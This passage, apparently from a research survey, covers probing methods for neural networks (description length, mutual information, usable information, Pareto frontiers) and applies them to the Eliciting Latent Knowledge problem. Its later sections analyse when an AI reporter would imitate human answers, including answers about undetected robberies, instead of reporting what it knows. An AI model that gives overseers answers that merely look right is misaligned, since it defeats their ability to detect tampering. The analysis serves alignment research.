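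Voita and Titov report that the random model's compression (the uniform codelength divided by the actual one) is closer to the embedding layer's than to the trained model's on every task. Their layer 1 figures support this for the online code, but not for the variational code on parts of speech and dependencies. On coreference, the variational code is longer for the trained model's second layer (56.8 kilobits) than for the random model's (54.3 kilobits). Codelength therefore makes the effect of training easier to see in most cases, but not all.

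### Why few examples and small probes measure the same thing

Hewitt and Liang found that smaller probes and smaller training sets both raise selectivity in tagging. Voita and Titov explain both effects by the strength of the regularity linking representations to labels. If the regularity is strong, a simple rule captures it, and a few examples are enough to find the rule. In the lookup-table example, the number of entries is both the size of the probe and the number of labels Alice has to send without compression.

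In classical statistics the link is exact up to a constant. Suppose the labels really come from a model with $d$ parameters that the data can pin down. Then, as Blier and Ollivier recount, sending the parameters first and learning them online both take

$$L=nH(Y\mid X)+\frac d2\log_2n+O(1)$$

bits, given some further technical assumptions. The first term is the uncertainty about the labels that remains even with the right model. The second is the cost of the parameters. With $n$ examples, one can estimate a parameter to within about $1/\sqrt n$, and stating it to that precision takes $\tfrac12\log_2n$ bits, or about 10 bits for the 950,028 words of the tagging task.

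Neural networks rarely satisfy these assumptions, but a weaker link remains. Once Bob has all the labels, he can train the final probe himself, so the bits he received must be enough to determine it. In *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) formalized this argument. They proved that, under one condition, the average model code of the online code is at least the average number of bits needed to describe the trained weights with the best code for the weights this training procedure tends to produce. If training involves randomness, the bound applies only to the part of the description that depends on the labels.

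The condition fails if the network underfits, or if it memorizes so strongly that its weights almost determine the labels. In the experiments, three badly underfitted image classifiers had a negative model code. A probe that has memorized a control task may come close to the second case, so the theorem is more reliable for real labels than for random ones.

### Probing as Bayesian model selection

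Immer, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues (2021), in *Probing as Quantifying Inductive Bias*, reach a closely related measure from Bayesian statistics. They ask how probable the observed labels would be if one drew the probe's weights at random from its prior. For a probe specification $P$, which consists of a design and a prior $\alpha_P$, this probability is the evidence:

$$p(y_{1:n}\mid x_{1:n},P)=\int p_\theta(y_{1:n}\mid x_{1:n})\,\alpha_P(\theta)\,d\theta.$$

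A flexible probe spreads its probability over many possible labelings, which leaves less for each. If one design can produce only 4 labelings and another can produce 256, all equally likely, the correct labeling has probability 1/4 under the first and 1/256 under the second, which correspond to codelengths of 2 and 8 bits. A simpler design doesn't always give a shorter code, because a design that can't produce the correct labeling gives it probability zero. The probability a design gives the correct labeling is called the evidence. Its negative logarithm is the Bayesian codelength, and the variational code is an upper bound on that length.

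Immer and colleagues use the evidence to compare representations, choosing the best probe for each one. Across 28 tasks, random vectors never beat pretrained representations. fastText's static word vectors, which are built from pieces of words, beat the contextual model BERT on tense in most languages and on all word-level tasks in Turkish.

For words and dependency arcs, the best probe for an informative representation usually had at least one hidden layer. But even linear probes could be too complex. On German part-of-speech tags, a linear probe without enough weight decay overfitted, and the best linear probes had many weights pushed close to zero. Whether a probe is linear is therefore a poor measure of its capacity.

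### Two properties that matter for a reporter

Voita and Titov discuss only probes, so what follows about reporters is an inference. A codelength always depends on choices made before training, which in the variational code means the choice of prior. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) notes that, in any code of this kind, at most $2^k$ predictors can have descriptions of $k$ bits or fewer. A prior that gives some reporters short descriptions must therefore give others long ones, and nothing in the formula favors true answers.

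The online code depends instead on the training procedure. In *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) write the codelength as a function of the data, the starting weights and the training algorithm, and note that it also varies with the order of the examples. They study when fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) brings out an ability the model already had and when it teaches a new one. The same labels can take very different numbers of bits to encode, depending on the starting weights. For example, a reporter that starts from a model trained on human writing may need few bits to learn to answer as people do.

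The amount of data also affects which layer has the shorter code. Whitney, Song and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors*, measured online code lengths for the same ELMo tagging task. The embedding layer's code was 12% shorter than layer 1's with 461 labelled words, but 76% longer with 474,838.

They explain such reversals with an invented example. One representation is a copy of the label that is wrong some fixed share of the time, and the other is a string of $d$ bits that determines the label by a hidden rule. The noisy copy is useful at once but never gets better, while the string is useless until the probe has seen about $d$ examples and then gives perfect answers. Learning the rule adds a roughly fixed number of bits to the code, but errors keep adding bits as the number of labels grows. So the number of questions that people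 label affects whether a simple, slightly inaccurate reporter has a shorter code than a complex, accurate one.

Codelength also leaves out computation time. Alice and Bob can retrain their probe as often as the online code requires without sending any extra bits, and a network that applies the same weights a thousand times has no more weights to describe than one that applies them once. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) accounts for computation time by allowing only programs that finish within a set limit. The omission hardly matters for Voita and Titov's probes, which all have one or two hidden layers and run quickly. But a reporter might need a long computation to answer a question about the SmartVault. The model code for a short program that runs a long search through possible explanations of a video is no larger than the code for an equally short program that reads one number from the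 predictor's state.

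## Should a probe be simple? Mutual information and the Pareto frontier

Selectivity and codelength both penalize a probe for memorization. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* argues instead that researchers should use the most accurate probe they can train, however large it is.

### The case for the strongest probe

The argument begins with what probing should measure. If researchers want to know how much a representation $R$ reveals about a label $T$, such as a part-of-speech tag, the natural measure is the mutual information

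$$I(T;R)=H(T)-H(T\mid R).$$

Here $H(T)$ is the average uncertainty about the label in bits, and $H(T\mid R)$ is the uncertainty that remains once the representation is known.

Nobody can compute $H(T\mid R)$ directly, because it depends on the true distribution of labels and representations. A probe $q$ gives an estimate, though, since its average cross-entropy on new text is

$$H_q(T\mid R)=H(T\mid R)+\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p(\cdot\mid R)\,\|\,q(\cdot\mid R)\big)\big].$$

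The last term is the probe's error, which is never negative. Subtracting the cross-entropy from $H(T)$ therefore gives a lower bound on the mutual information, and a better probe gives a tighter bound. For English tags, $H(T)$ is 3.61 bits and the best probe on the language model BERT leaves 0.23 bits of uncertainty, so BERT's vectors carry at least 3.38 bits about the tag. A weaker probe that left 0.50 bits would lower the bound to 3.11, even though BERT's vectors would carry the same information.

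It follows that one should choose the probe with the lowest cross-entropy, whatever its size. Each estimate in the paper comes from the best of 50 networks trained with randomly chosen settings. On this view, there is "no difference" between a probe that learns the task and a representation that encodes it, because a probe can predict labels from $R$ only if $R$ carries information about them. A probe may therefore also memorize each word's usual tag. Hewitt and Liang found that only a linear probe separated two representations. The paper concludes from this that one representation makes the information easier to reach, not that the other lacks it.

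### A representation holds no more than the sentence

The same framework leads to an awkward result. The data-processing inequality states that no function $c$ can add information:

$$I(T;R)\ge I\big(T;c(R)\big).$$

BERT is itself a function of the sentence $S$, so its vectors can't tell us more about the tags than the sentence does. They probably don't tell us less either. There are only countably many sentences, and the chance that two of them get exactly the same real-valued vectors is vanishingly small. If no two do, one can in principle recover the sentence from the vectors, and applying the inequality twice gives

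$$I(T;S)\ge I\big(T;\mathrm{BERT}(S)\big)\ge I\big(T;\mathrm{BERT}^{-1}(\mathrm{BERT}(S))\big)=I(T;S).$$

All the quantities must be equal, so a perfect probe would find exactly as much syntax in BERT as in the raw text. This result does not depend on BERT's training. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) show in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, ignoring rounding, transformers with random weights also almost surely map different inputs to different representations, so mutual information is the same for a trained network and an untrained one. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* accepts that perfect probes therefore reveal facts about language and nothing about the representation.

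Real probes are imperfect, so the paper still compares representations. Unlike a control task, a control function leaves the labels alone and removes information from the representation. The ones in the paper map each contextual vector to its word and then to a fixed vector for that word, which discards the context. The gain is the information lost in this way:

$$\mathcal{G}=I(T;R)-I\big(T;c(R)\big)=H\big(T\mid c(R)\big)-H(T\mid R).$$

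Researchers estimate it as the difference between two probes' cross-entropies. The results below, in bits, compare multilingual BERT with fastText word vectors in four of the eleven languages:

| Language | Tags: $H(T)$ | Left with fastText | Left with BERT | Estimated gain | Dependency labels: estimated gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 3.61 | 0.39 | 0.23 | 0.16 | 0.55 |
| Korean | 3.04 | 0.60 | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.36 |
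| Tamil | 3.15 | 0.47 | 0.58 | −0.11 | 0.06 |
| Turkish | 3.03 | 0.23 | 0.36 | −0.13 | 0.05 |

BERT had a positive gain for tags in only five languages, and never more than 9% of $H(T)$. For dependency labels, which name the grammatical relation between two words, the gain was positive in every language, but the highest, in English, was only 12%.

A true gain can't be negative, because discarding context never adds information. The estimated gain equals the true gain plus the error of the fastText probe minus the error of the BERT probe. In Turkish, the BERT probe's error must therefore exceed the fastText probe's by at least 0.13 bits, even though each was the best of 50. The information is in BERT's vectors, but a probe trained on 38,000 words did not extract it.

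*An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) finds that control tasks and control functions are equivalent as long as the control is random. It recommends using either one to select probes, instead of cross-entropy alone.

### Why the strongest reporter may be a human simulator

No source applies the mutual-information argument to reporters, but we can see from the definitions where it would fail. In ELK the labels $T$ are people's answers. A reporter with lower cross-entropy gives a tighter estimate of how much the predictor's state reveals about those answers, but ARC wants to know about the diamond itself. If the camera fools people, the human simulator is the ideal probe for $T$ even though its answers about the diamond are wrong.

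Easy questions can favor the human simulator as well. Suppose people get 2% of them wrong, and their mistakes can be predicted from what they saw. The human simulator copies these mistakes, so its cross-entropy can fall to zero. The direct translator agrees with 98% of the labels. If nothing in its answers indicates which labels are wrong, its cross-entropy is at least 0.14 bits per question, so choosing the strongest reporter means choosing the human simulator.

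The data-processing inequality also limits what "latent knowledge" can mean. The predictor computes its state from the video so far and the planned actions, both of which people can see. If the computation adds no randomness, the state has no more mutual information with the diamond's location than those inputs have. An observer with unlimited computing power and perfect knowledge of how the world works could infer the robbery from the inputs alone. The predictor has already done much of that inference, so the robbery may be far easier to read from its state. ELK therefore needs a definition of information that depends on who is extracting it.

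### Usable information

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* ends by calling for a rigorous definition of ease of extraction. Counting a probe's layers would not be enough, because a network with one wide enough hidden layer can approximate any continuous function.

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, had just proposed a definition. They fix a family $\mathcal{V}$ of predictors that the observer may use, and measure how much the best member of the family gains from seeing $X$ when it predicts $Y$:

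$$I_{\mathcal V}(X\to Y)=\inf_{f\in\mathcal V}\mathbb{E}\big[-\log f[\varnothing](y)\big]-\inf_{f\in\mathcal V}\mathbb{E}\big[-\log f[x](y)\big].$$

Here $\varnothing$ means the predictor gets no input. The family must allow predictors to ignore their input, which ensures that usable information is never negative. If $\mathcal V$ contains every possible function, usable information equals mutual information, so the advice to use the strongest probe amounts to assuming an observer without limits.

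Computation can create usable information for a limited observer. Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message, which has the same mutual information with the sender's plans as the plain text but is useless to a reader who can't decrypt it. To see how this applies to probes, let $x_1$ and $x_2$ be two independent fair coin tosses, and let the label be 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. The pair determines the label, so the mutual information is 1 bit. A linear probe can do no better than guess, so the information usable by it is 0. If a network's next layer computes a third number that is 1 when the tosses differ and 0 when they match, the usable information rises to 1 bit while the mutual information stays the same.

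Pimentel and Cotterell (2021), in *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing*, instead attribute the problem to mutual information's assumption that the true distribution is known. They define a version for an agent that has to learn the distribution from limited data. Under this version, processing can help and more data can add information.

Usable information leaves open which probe family to choose. Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, narrow the choice with an argument from symmetry. They prove that if two language models give identical output scores, their final hidden states differ only by an affine map (a linear transformation plus a shift), under some technical conditions. A fair probe family should therefore not depend on which of these equivalent coordinate systems a model uses. If scores from the family also form a space with finitely many dimensions,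 the only nonzero families that qualify are those containing all polynomials up to some fixed degree. Linear probes are the case of degree 1, but the theorem doesn't determine which degree to use. On a task about agreement between words, a degree-2 probe beat linear probes by 17 to 20 points of AUROC, a measure of how well scores separate two classes.

The hope in ELK can be stated more precisely with usable information than with mutual information. The hope is that, for some family of feasible reporters, the predictor's state contains much more usable information about the diamond than the observations do. The definition of usable information does not identify such a family, and researchers can't estimate usable information for undetectable robberies without true labels. If they use people's answers as labels instead, any family that contains the human simulator will appear to extract a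 lot of information.

### Plotting accuracy against complexity

*Pareto Probing* (Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues, 2020), which shares several authors with the mutual-information paper, argues against seeking accuracy alone or simplicity alone. Seeking only accuracy reveals facts about language rather than about the representation, for the reason given above. Seeking only simplicity favors one-hot vectors, which identify the word and nothing else, because a very simple probe can hardly use anything beyond word identity. The paper proposes training many probes and keeping the Pareto frontier, which consists of the probes that no other probe beats on both accuracy and simplicity.

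Plotting a frontier requires a measure of complexity. For a linear probe with weight matrix $W$, Pimentel and colleagues use two measures based on the singular values $\sigma_i$, which describe how strongly the matrix stretches its input in different directions. The rank counts the nonzero singular values, and the nuclear norm adds them up:

$$\|W\|_*=\sum_i\sigma_i(W).$$

They limit the rank by factoring $W$ into two thin matrices, which restricts what the probe can represent. To control the nuclear norm, they add a penalty $\lambda\|W\|_*$ to the training loss, which penalizes matrices with a larger nuclear norm more heavily but doesn't rule any out.

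Measures like these depend on the form of the probe. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) describes a probe that multiplies learned vectors for the squares of a game board with vectors for their contents. Although this probe is more intricate than a linear probe, it matched the linear probe's 99% accuracy with fewer parameters (56,582 instead of 98,304).

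Pimentel and colleagues therefore also measure complexity by memorization. They shuffle the labels of individual words, train the same probe design on the shuffled labels, and record its training accuracy. In a variant, they also shuffle the words so that the probe can't use sentence structure to memorize the labels. Like control tasks, this measures the probe design rather than a particular trained probe, but the same word can get different labels.

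To compare representations by a single number, they compute the hypervolume. With two criteria, this is an area. As *Pareto optimal proxy metrics* (2023) explains, it covers the points that the frontier dominates, down to a chosen reference point. Consider three invented probes, with complexity on a scale from 0 to 1 and a reference point at complexity 1 and accuracy 0:

| Probe | Complexity | Accuracy | Area |
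|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0.70 | (0.5 − 0.2) × 0.70 = 0.21 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.90 | (1 − 0.5) × 0.90 = 0.45 |
| C | 0.8 | 0.85 | 0, because B is simpler and more accurate |

The hypervolume is 0.66, but it depends on where the scale ends. This is a problem for the nuclear norm, which has no upper limit. If the scale ran to 2, the area would be 1.56, or 0.78 after dividing by 2. Pimentel and colleagues cap the norm at 400 in their labelling experiments and advise publishing the curves along with the hypervolume. *Pareto Optimization to Accelerate Multi-Objective Virtual Screening* (2023), a drug discovery paper, warns that a few outliers can change a hypervolume considerably.

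### Easy tasks and full parsing

The experiments covered five languages. For each combination of language, representation and task, Pimentel and colleagues trained 100 linear probes and 50 networks with up to five hidden layers. They started with tagging and dependency labelling, and then moved to full dependency parsing, in which the probe has to find the parent of every word in the sentence. The hypervolumes for tagging and parsing were:

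| Language | Tagging, nuclear norm: fastText | BERT | Tagging, rank: fastText | BERT | Parsing, shuffled labels: fastText | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basque | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.35 | 0.45 |
| English | 0.87 | 0.91 | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.57 |
| Finnish | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.38 | 0.51 |
| Marathi | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.27 | 0.25 |
| Turkish | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.35 | 0.39 |

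When probe complexity is measured by the nuclear norm, fastText beats BERT at tagging in Basque, Finnish and Turkish, even though fastText represents each word without using its context. Pimentel and colleagues attribute this to the task. A lookup table that gives each word its most common tag is right 83% to 87% of the time in every language except Marathi (72%), so context can add little accuracy. The result also depends on the complexity measure. With rank instead of the nuclear norm, BERT beats fastText in Basque and Finnish.

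Parsing depends on the whole sentence, so a standard parser has a part that processes context. Pimentel and colleagues removed that part so that the probe had to rely on the context already in the vectors. BERT then performed clearly best in every language except Marathi, which has by far the least training data.

A frontier can also show changes during training that the most complex probe alone would not reveal. Sutter and colleagues tested whether Pythia language models implement a given algorithm for working out who receives something in a sentence. They trained a map from the model's hidden states to the algorithm's variables, swapped values between sentences, and checked whether the output changed as it would under the algorithm. For the 410-million-parameter model, an eight-layer map gave a nearly perfect match throughout training, even at the start, when the model's weights were random.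 The model began to solve the task only around step 3,000. Simpler maps reached a good match later, and linear maps came close to one only by the end of training.

Sutter and colleagues write that the probing literature never resolved its debate about how complex a probe should be. Many researchers still choose linear probes because they fear that a larger probe would solve the task itself. *How Do LLMs and VLMs Understand Viewpoint Rotation Without Vision?* (2026) uses linear probes for this reason. Its preliminary tests with non-linear probes gave higher scores but led to the same conclusions.

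### Removing weights instead of adding a probe

Cao, Sanh and Rush (2021), in *Low-Complexity Probing via Finding Subnetworks*, lower complexity in a different way. Instead of putting a new network on top of the model, they search for a part of the model that already performs the task. Each weight $\phi_i$ gets a mask $Z_i$ between 0 and 1, and training adjusts the masks, but not the weights, to minimize

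$$\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(x,y)\in D}\mathbb{E}_Z\big[L\big(f(x;\phi*Z),y\big)\big]+\lambda\cdot\big(\text{expected share of nonzero masks}\big).$$

Masks that vary continuously allow gradient descent to work. Afterwards a threshold turns each one into 0 or 1, as *Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization* (2025) explains in reusing the method. Cao and colleagues compared subnetworks of BERT with a one-hidden-layer network probe (MLP), on the trained model and on copies with randomly reset weights. Scores are percentages:

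| Task | Trained: subnetwork | MLP | Encoder reset: subnetwork | MLP | Everything reset: subnetwork | MLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tagging | 93.4 | 90.3 | 87.5 | 86.5 | 71.5 | 69.2 |
| Dependency parsing | 86.9 | 76.7 | 54.3 | 54.1 | 39.8 | 42.8 |
| Named entities | 87.9 | 84.8 | 68.1 | 69.4 | 30.8 | 53.3 |

The subnetworks do better on the trained model in every task. The paper's abstract also says they do worse on random models, as a good probe should, but this is true in only three of the six comparisons.

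Cao and colleagues measured complexity as the bits needed to send the probe's parameters. A mask takes one bit, and one mask can cover a whole matrix. With just 72 bits, one for each of BERT's 72 large weight matrices, the subnetwork probe was still accurate at tagging and parsing, while the MLP's accuracy dropped sharply at around 20,000 bits. The 72 bits don't include the output layer that both probes train. For tagging, that layer is a linear classifier with roughly 12,000 weights, so the whole subnetwork probe takes far more than 72 bits.

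Cao and colleagues do not discuss reporters, but if this method were applied to one, reusing any computation the predictor already contains would add little to the reporter's measured complexity. That would help the direct translator if the predictor contains most of the translation, and the human simulator if the predictor has learned to model people, as it might if its videos show guards reacting to what they see. Masking also changes the predictor's computation, so a subnetwork's answer may not reflect what the full predictor computed.

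### A frontier of reporters

A frontier for reporters is only as informative as the questions used to score it. The example below is invented, with complexity again on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Reporter | Complexity | Accuracy on easy questions | Accuracy where the camera fools people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human simulator | 0.3 | 99% | 0% |
| Direct translator | 0.6 | 99% | 95% |

On easy questions the human simulator alone accounts for the whole hypervolume, 0.7 × 0.99 = 0.69, and the direct translator adds nothing. If the two complexities were swapped, the curve would look exactly the same, so it can't show which reporter training has found. On cases where the camera fools people, the human simulator contributes nothing and the direct translator contributes 0.4 × 0.95 = 0.38. The curve now stays at zero up to complexity 0.6 and then jumps. (Whether the human simulator really is the simpler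 of the two is a separate question.)

Moving to harder tasks worked for Pimentel and colleagues, but it does not have the same effect in eliciting latent knowledge. Even if a question takes experts a week to answer correctly, a simulator of those experts and the direct translator will give the same answer. To test which one a reporter is, researchers need questions that the labellers get wrong and someone else can answer correctly. They can create such questions in experiments, for instance by hiding evidence from the labellers.

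Such a test should also include every reporter that training produces, not just those on the frontier. The frontier keeps only the most accurate reporter at each level of complexity, and identifying that reporter requires the true answers. Suppose that at some capacity one training run in ten yields a direct translator and the other nine yield human simulators. The frontier would show 95% accuracy at that capacity, but someone who could check answers only to easy questions could not tell which of the ten reporters to use.

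## Which is simpler, the direct translator or the human simulator?

In the invented frontier above, the human simulator was the simpler reporter. If the direct translator were simpler instead, researchers could exclude the simulator by limiting capacity. With perfect labels the two have the same loss on easy questions, so a penalty on complexity would decide between them. Training would minimize

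$$L(\theta)+\lambda\,C(\theta),$$

where $L$ is the loss on human-labelled answers and $C$ is the reporter's complexity. Any positive $\lambda$ favors the reporter with the lower $C$, unless $\lambda$ is so large that training gives up on accurate answers.

Christiano and colleagues examine this penalty before any other regularizer. In their pseudocode, $C$ is the sum of the squared weights and $\lambda$ is 0.1, but they don't commit to a particular measure because they expect a single counterexample to defeat early stopping, weight decay and all similar methods. In this section, $C$ is the number of bits needed to describe a reporter to someone who already has the predictor. This is close to the model code in Voita and Titov's codelength.

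### Why translation might be simpler

The direct translator computes $r_q(T(s))$ and the human simulator computes $r_q(H(O(s)))$. Both need $r_q$, the step that reads the answer off the human nodes, so it drops out of the comparison. The translator is simpler if

$$C(T)<C(O)+C(H).$$

Human inference, $H$, is large because it includes both people's beliefs about how things affect one another (robbers open doors, cameras record what is in front of them, diamonds stay where they are) and a procedure for reasoning from evidence back to causes. The translation, $T$, only needs to define each human concept in terms of the predictor's variables. It can leave out how diamonds, robbers and cameras interact, because the predictor has already inferred what happened.

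Limiting the reporter to narrower questions should make the translator even simpler relative to the simulator. Christiano and colleagues suggest training a separate reporter for one kind of question, or even for a single question, such as whether there is a diamond in a certain place. The translator then has to define only a few concepts, while the simulator still needs the whole human model to answer well. A reporter that can answer one question is of little use by itself, but if researchers trusted it, they could train a general reporter that has to agree with it.

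### Why translation might be more complex

The counterexample relies on the fact that the right-hand side of the inequality depends only on people and what they observe. Using a much larger predictor leaves $C(H)$ unchanged but may raise $C(T)$, and Christiano and colleagues see no obvious upper bound on the increase.

They give the example of a reporter that has to say how many people are in a room. If the predictor represents rigid bodies, a person is a fairly simple function of its variables. The function is longer if the predictor represents molecules, longer again for atoms, and longer still for fields. At some point the translation takes more bits than the human model, even for this one question.

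They concede that the example is unrealistic and that it could not continue forever, since the physical world has finite complexity. They also worry less about a gap between atoms and everyday objects than about other mismatches, because they expect suitable regularization to pick out the right translation fairly easily. They are most concerned about predictors whose internal variables don't match any abstraction a person would recognize, at any level. Large language models contain some structure that researchers can recognize and much that they can't, so translation may already be complex for existing networks.

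The problem might arise at a larger size in real, messy networks than in a tidy Bayes net. Christiano and colleagues offer a caricature in which a method that works for a Bayes net of up to $10^9$ parameters might work for a real network of up to $10^{12}$, because most of the real network's parameters would not belong to a single model of the world.

### The Game of Life

An appendix to the report makes the argument more precise with Conway's Game of Life, which is played on a grid of cells that are either alive or dead. A live cell survives to the next step if two or three of its eight neighbors are alive. A dead cell comes alive if exactly three of its neighbors are alive. All other cells are dead at the next step. The predictor has learned these rules, and its state is a probability distribution over the histories of the grid that are consistent with the observations.

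The people in this world cannot see cells. They see only how many cells are alive in each block of 1,000 by 1,000, and they explain the changing counts by objects:

| Object | Live cells | Behavior |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | Stays still |
| B | 3 | Moves back and forth |
| C | 6 to 8 | Flickers |
| D | 5 | Moves diagonally at speed 1 |
| E | 13 | Moves straight at speed 2 |

They also have rules about where objects come from. When two objects collide, they turn into an "Active" region, which grows and shrinks at random. At each step an Active region has a 5% chance of decaying into an A and a 2% chance of emitting a D, with similar figures for the other types. These rules let people predict, for example, that a D at position (4, 10) at step 30 will be at (5, 11) at step 34.

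Suppose every question is about the probability that a certain object is in a certain place at a certain time. The direct translator looks up the cell pattern for that object and adds up the probabilities of the histories in which the pattern occupies that place at that time. The human simulator works out the counts each history would produce, infers which objects a person would believe in after seeing those counts, and reports the person's probability. If some other arrangement of cells produced the same counts as a D, the simulator would report a D and the translator would not.

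Christiano and colleagues assume that extracting the counts and checking a grid for a pattern both take few bits. The remaining difference is that the translator needs the list of cell patterns, while the simulator needs the human rules about objects. The list grows in proportion to the number of cells in the objects, but the rules grow more slowly, since "moves diagonally at speed 1" is as long for a huge object as for a small one. If the objects are large enough, the translator may therefore be more complex than the simulator.

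The appendix gives no figures, so the ones below are invented. Let each of the five objects fill a box of $n$ cells. Recording whether each cell is alive takes one bit per cell, and the code that matches patterns to the grid takes another 200 bits. The human rules take 2,000 bits, plus four numbers for each object (its size and speed, for instance) that take $\log_2n$ bits each. Then

$$C_{\text{translator}}=200+5n,\qquad C_{\text{simulator}}=2000+20\log_2n.$$

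| Cells per object | Translator (bits) | Simulator (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 280 | 2,080 |
| 64 | 520 | 2,120 |
| 256 | 1,480 | 2,160 |
| 1,024 | 5,320 | 2,200 |
| 4,096 | 20,680 | 2,240 |

The translator and the simulator are equally complex at about 394 cells. Objects as small as A to E are far below that point, so with these figures the translator would be much simpler than the simulator in the world the appendix describes. If people ask about only one object, the translator's complexity falls to $200+n$, and the simulator still becomes the simpler reporter, but only above about 2,020 cells.

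Describing a pattern takes one bit per cell only if the pattern has no regularity. A checkerboard of 4,096 cells can be described in a few bits. The description length of a translation likewise depends on how much arbitrary detail it contains, and a predictor can be very large without adding much of that detail.

### Where a cap on capacity helps

These costs act as thresholds. Let $c_T$ be the lowest capacity at which a reporter can implement the direct translator, and $c_S$ the lowest at which it can implement the human simulator. The following table is not a published result, but it follows from these definitions:

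| Capacity allowed | If $c_T<c_S$ | If $c_S<c_T$ |
|---|---|---|
| Below both thresholds | Neither fits | Neither fits |
| Between the thresholds | Only the translator fits | Only the simulator fits |
| Above both thresholds | Both fit | Both fit |

If the translator needs less capacity than the simulator, a cap between the two requirements excludes only the simulator. If the translator needs more, any cap that allows it also allows the simulator. In the Game of Life example with 256-cell objects, any cap from 1,480 bits to just under 2,160 bits works. With 1,024-cell objects, a cap of 3,000 bits would allow only the simulator.

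Memorizing thousands of arbitrary labels takes more capacity than tagging parts of speech, so Hewitt and Liang could use small probes to prevent the first while still allowing the second. The human simulator does not have to memorize arbitrary labels, and it may need little capacity.

Unlike a cap, a penalty can be used without knowing the thresholds. It favors the translator when objects have 256 cells, even when both reporters fit, but it favors the simulator when objects have 1,024 cells. In that second case a generous cap is better, because it would leave the outcome to other tendencies of training.

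Researchers could also train reporters at many caps. Christiano and colleagues propose training a varied set of reporters and treating an action as suspect if any of them reports tampering. If $c_T<c_S$ and the caps are closely spaced, at least one reporter falls in the useful range, and its warning is enough to flag the action even if all the larger reporters are simulators. If $c_S<c_T$, no such range exists.

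### When the predictor already models people

So far the simulator has had to supply its own model of people, but a predictor whose videos show people may already contain one. If it does, a reporter that shares the predictor's weights can use that model. The simulator then only has to be complex enough to find the right output within the predictor, rather than to model a human completely.

*A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization*, a post that preceded ARC's report, describes this problem in an AI that learns both to do a task, such as making money, and to answer questions. Suppose the AI buys a stock because it expects a merger. It is meant to mention the merger when someone asks, but it might instead learn to predict what a person would answer. If its task already requires predicting people's behavior, it can reuse that machinery, whereas answering honestly may require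 new machinery to translate its model of the world into language.

If the predictor is a neural network, the two reporters could be almost equally simple. Christiano and colleagues imagine a predictor with one neuron that represents whether there is a diamond in the room. A reporter that reads this neuron is about as simple as a reporter can be. But the predictor may have another neuron that represents whether a person thinks there is a diamond, and a reporter that reads that one takes just as few bits to specify. They suggest telling the two neurons apart by how each relates to other neurons.

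Like the human simulator, the direct translator can reuse parts of the predictor. *Answering questions honestly instead of predicting human answers*, a post that grew out of work with Christiano, compares the two kinds of reuse. It considers a model that derives a set of statements about the world and then answers questions in one of two ways. The "honest embedding" translates the question into the model's internal language, finds the answer and translates it back. The "mimicry embedding" looks for a derived statement of the form "the human answers $a$ to question $q$" and outputs $a$. The mimicry embedding is much simpler on its own, because it treats the question as a string of characters and doesn't have to interpret it.

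However, a model of the world that includes people also includes a good deal about language, because people use it. Honest translation might reuse that information to offset its extra complexity, which the post's author finds very plausible. But if the model represents people as collections of neurons, there may be no easy way to extract their vocabulary. If it instead represents their reasoning at a higher level, including their biases, the simplest way to borrow their use of language would also copy their mistakes, and the reporter would again be imitating human answers.

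Christiano was mainly thinking of weight sharing when he first wrote about the problem, but Christiano and colleagues' argument does not depend on it. A reporter that could not reuse the predictor's model of people could still learn its own, and that might still be simpler than translation. A reporter that models people independently is also the more general counterexample, since it applies to predictors that have never had to represent a person.

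They also doubt that sharing weights with the predictor would favour the direct translator. They think both reporters account equally well for the part of the predictor that represents people, so the comparison depends on the rest of the predictor, as it would if no people were represented. In practice, they are wary of sharing weights because it may bias training towards imitation, even though it would help the reporter learn from fewer examples.

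### Making the translation pay for itself

Before ARC's report, Christiano had proposed a way to cancel the simulator's advantage when the predictor models people. Someone who knows what "diamond" and "room" mean, and knows that a person answers easy questions about them correctly, already knows a lot about that person. A model that already contains the translation should therefore need fewer additional bits to describe people.

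*Answering questions honestly instead of predicting human answers* analyzes a version with two stages. The first stage specifies the translator, the simulator and a model of the world with a human-sized hole in it. The second stage fills the hole with a model of people, on the condition that the translator and the simulator give the same answers on the training data. If few possible models of people meet this condition, it takes fewer bits to single out the right one:

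$$\text{bits saved}=-\log_2\Pr(\text{the two agree on the training data}).$$

The probability refers to a model of people drawn at random from a simplicity prior, under which a model with a description of $k$ bits has a probability of about $2^{-k}$. With invented numbers, the best case looks like this:

| Bits for | Simulator alone | Translator alone | Both, with the condition |
|---|---|---|---|
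| World without people | 100,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Model of people | 20,000 | 20,000 | 12,000 |
| Translator | – | 8,000 | 8,000 |
| Simulator | 1,000 | – | 1,000 |
| Total | 121,000 | 128,000 | 121,000 |

Specifying the direct translator takes 8,000 bits, but it saves the same number of bits on the model of people. This only produces a tie with the human simulator, so the proposal needed a second step to favor honest answers.

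The tie is hard to secure because the model has to specify which of its parameters belong to which stage, and the post has no satisfactory answer to how much complexity that adds. A more serious problem is that an unwanted model can exploit conditions too. For instance, it could require that the second stage allow one part of each training video to predict the rest. This condition is so strong that it might determine most of the model of the world, including how people use language. Also requiring the translator and simulator to agree would then reduce the complexity very little, and the translator would again add its full complexity.

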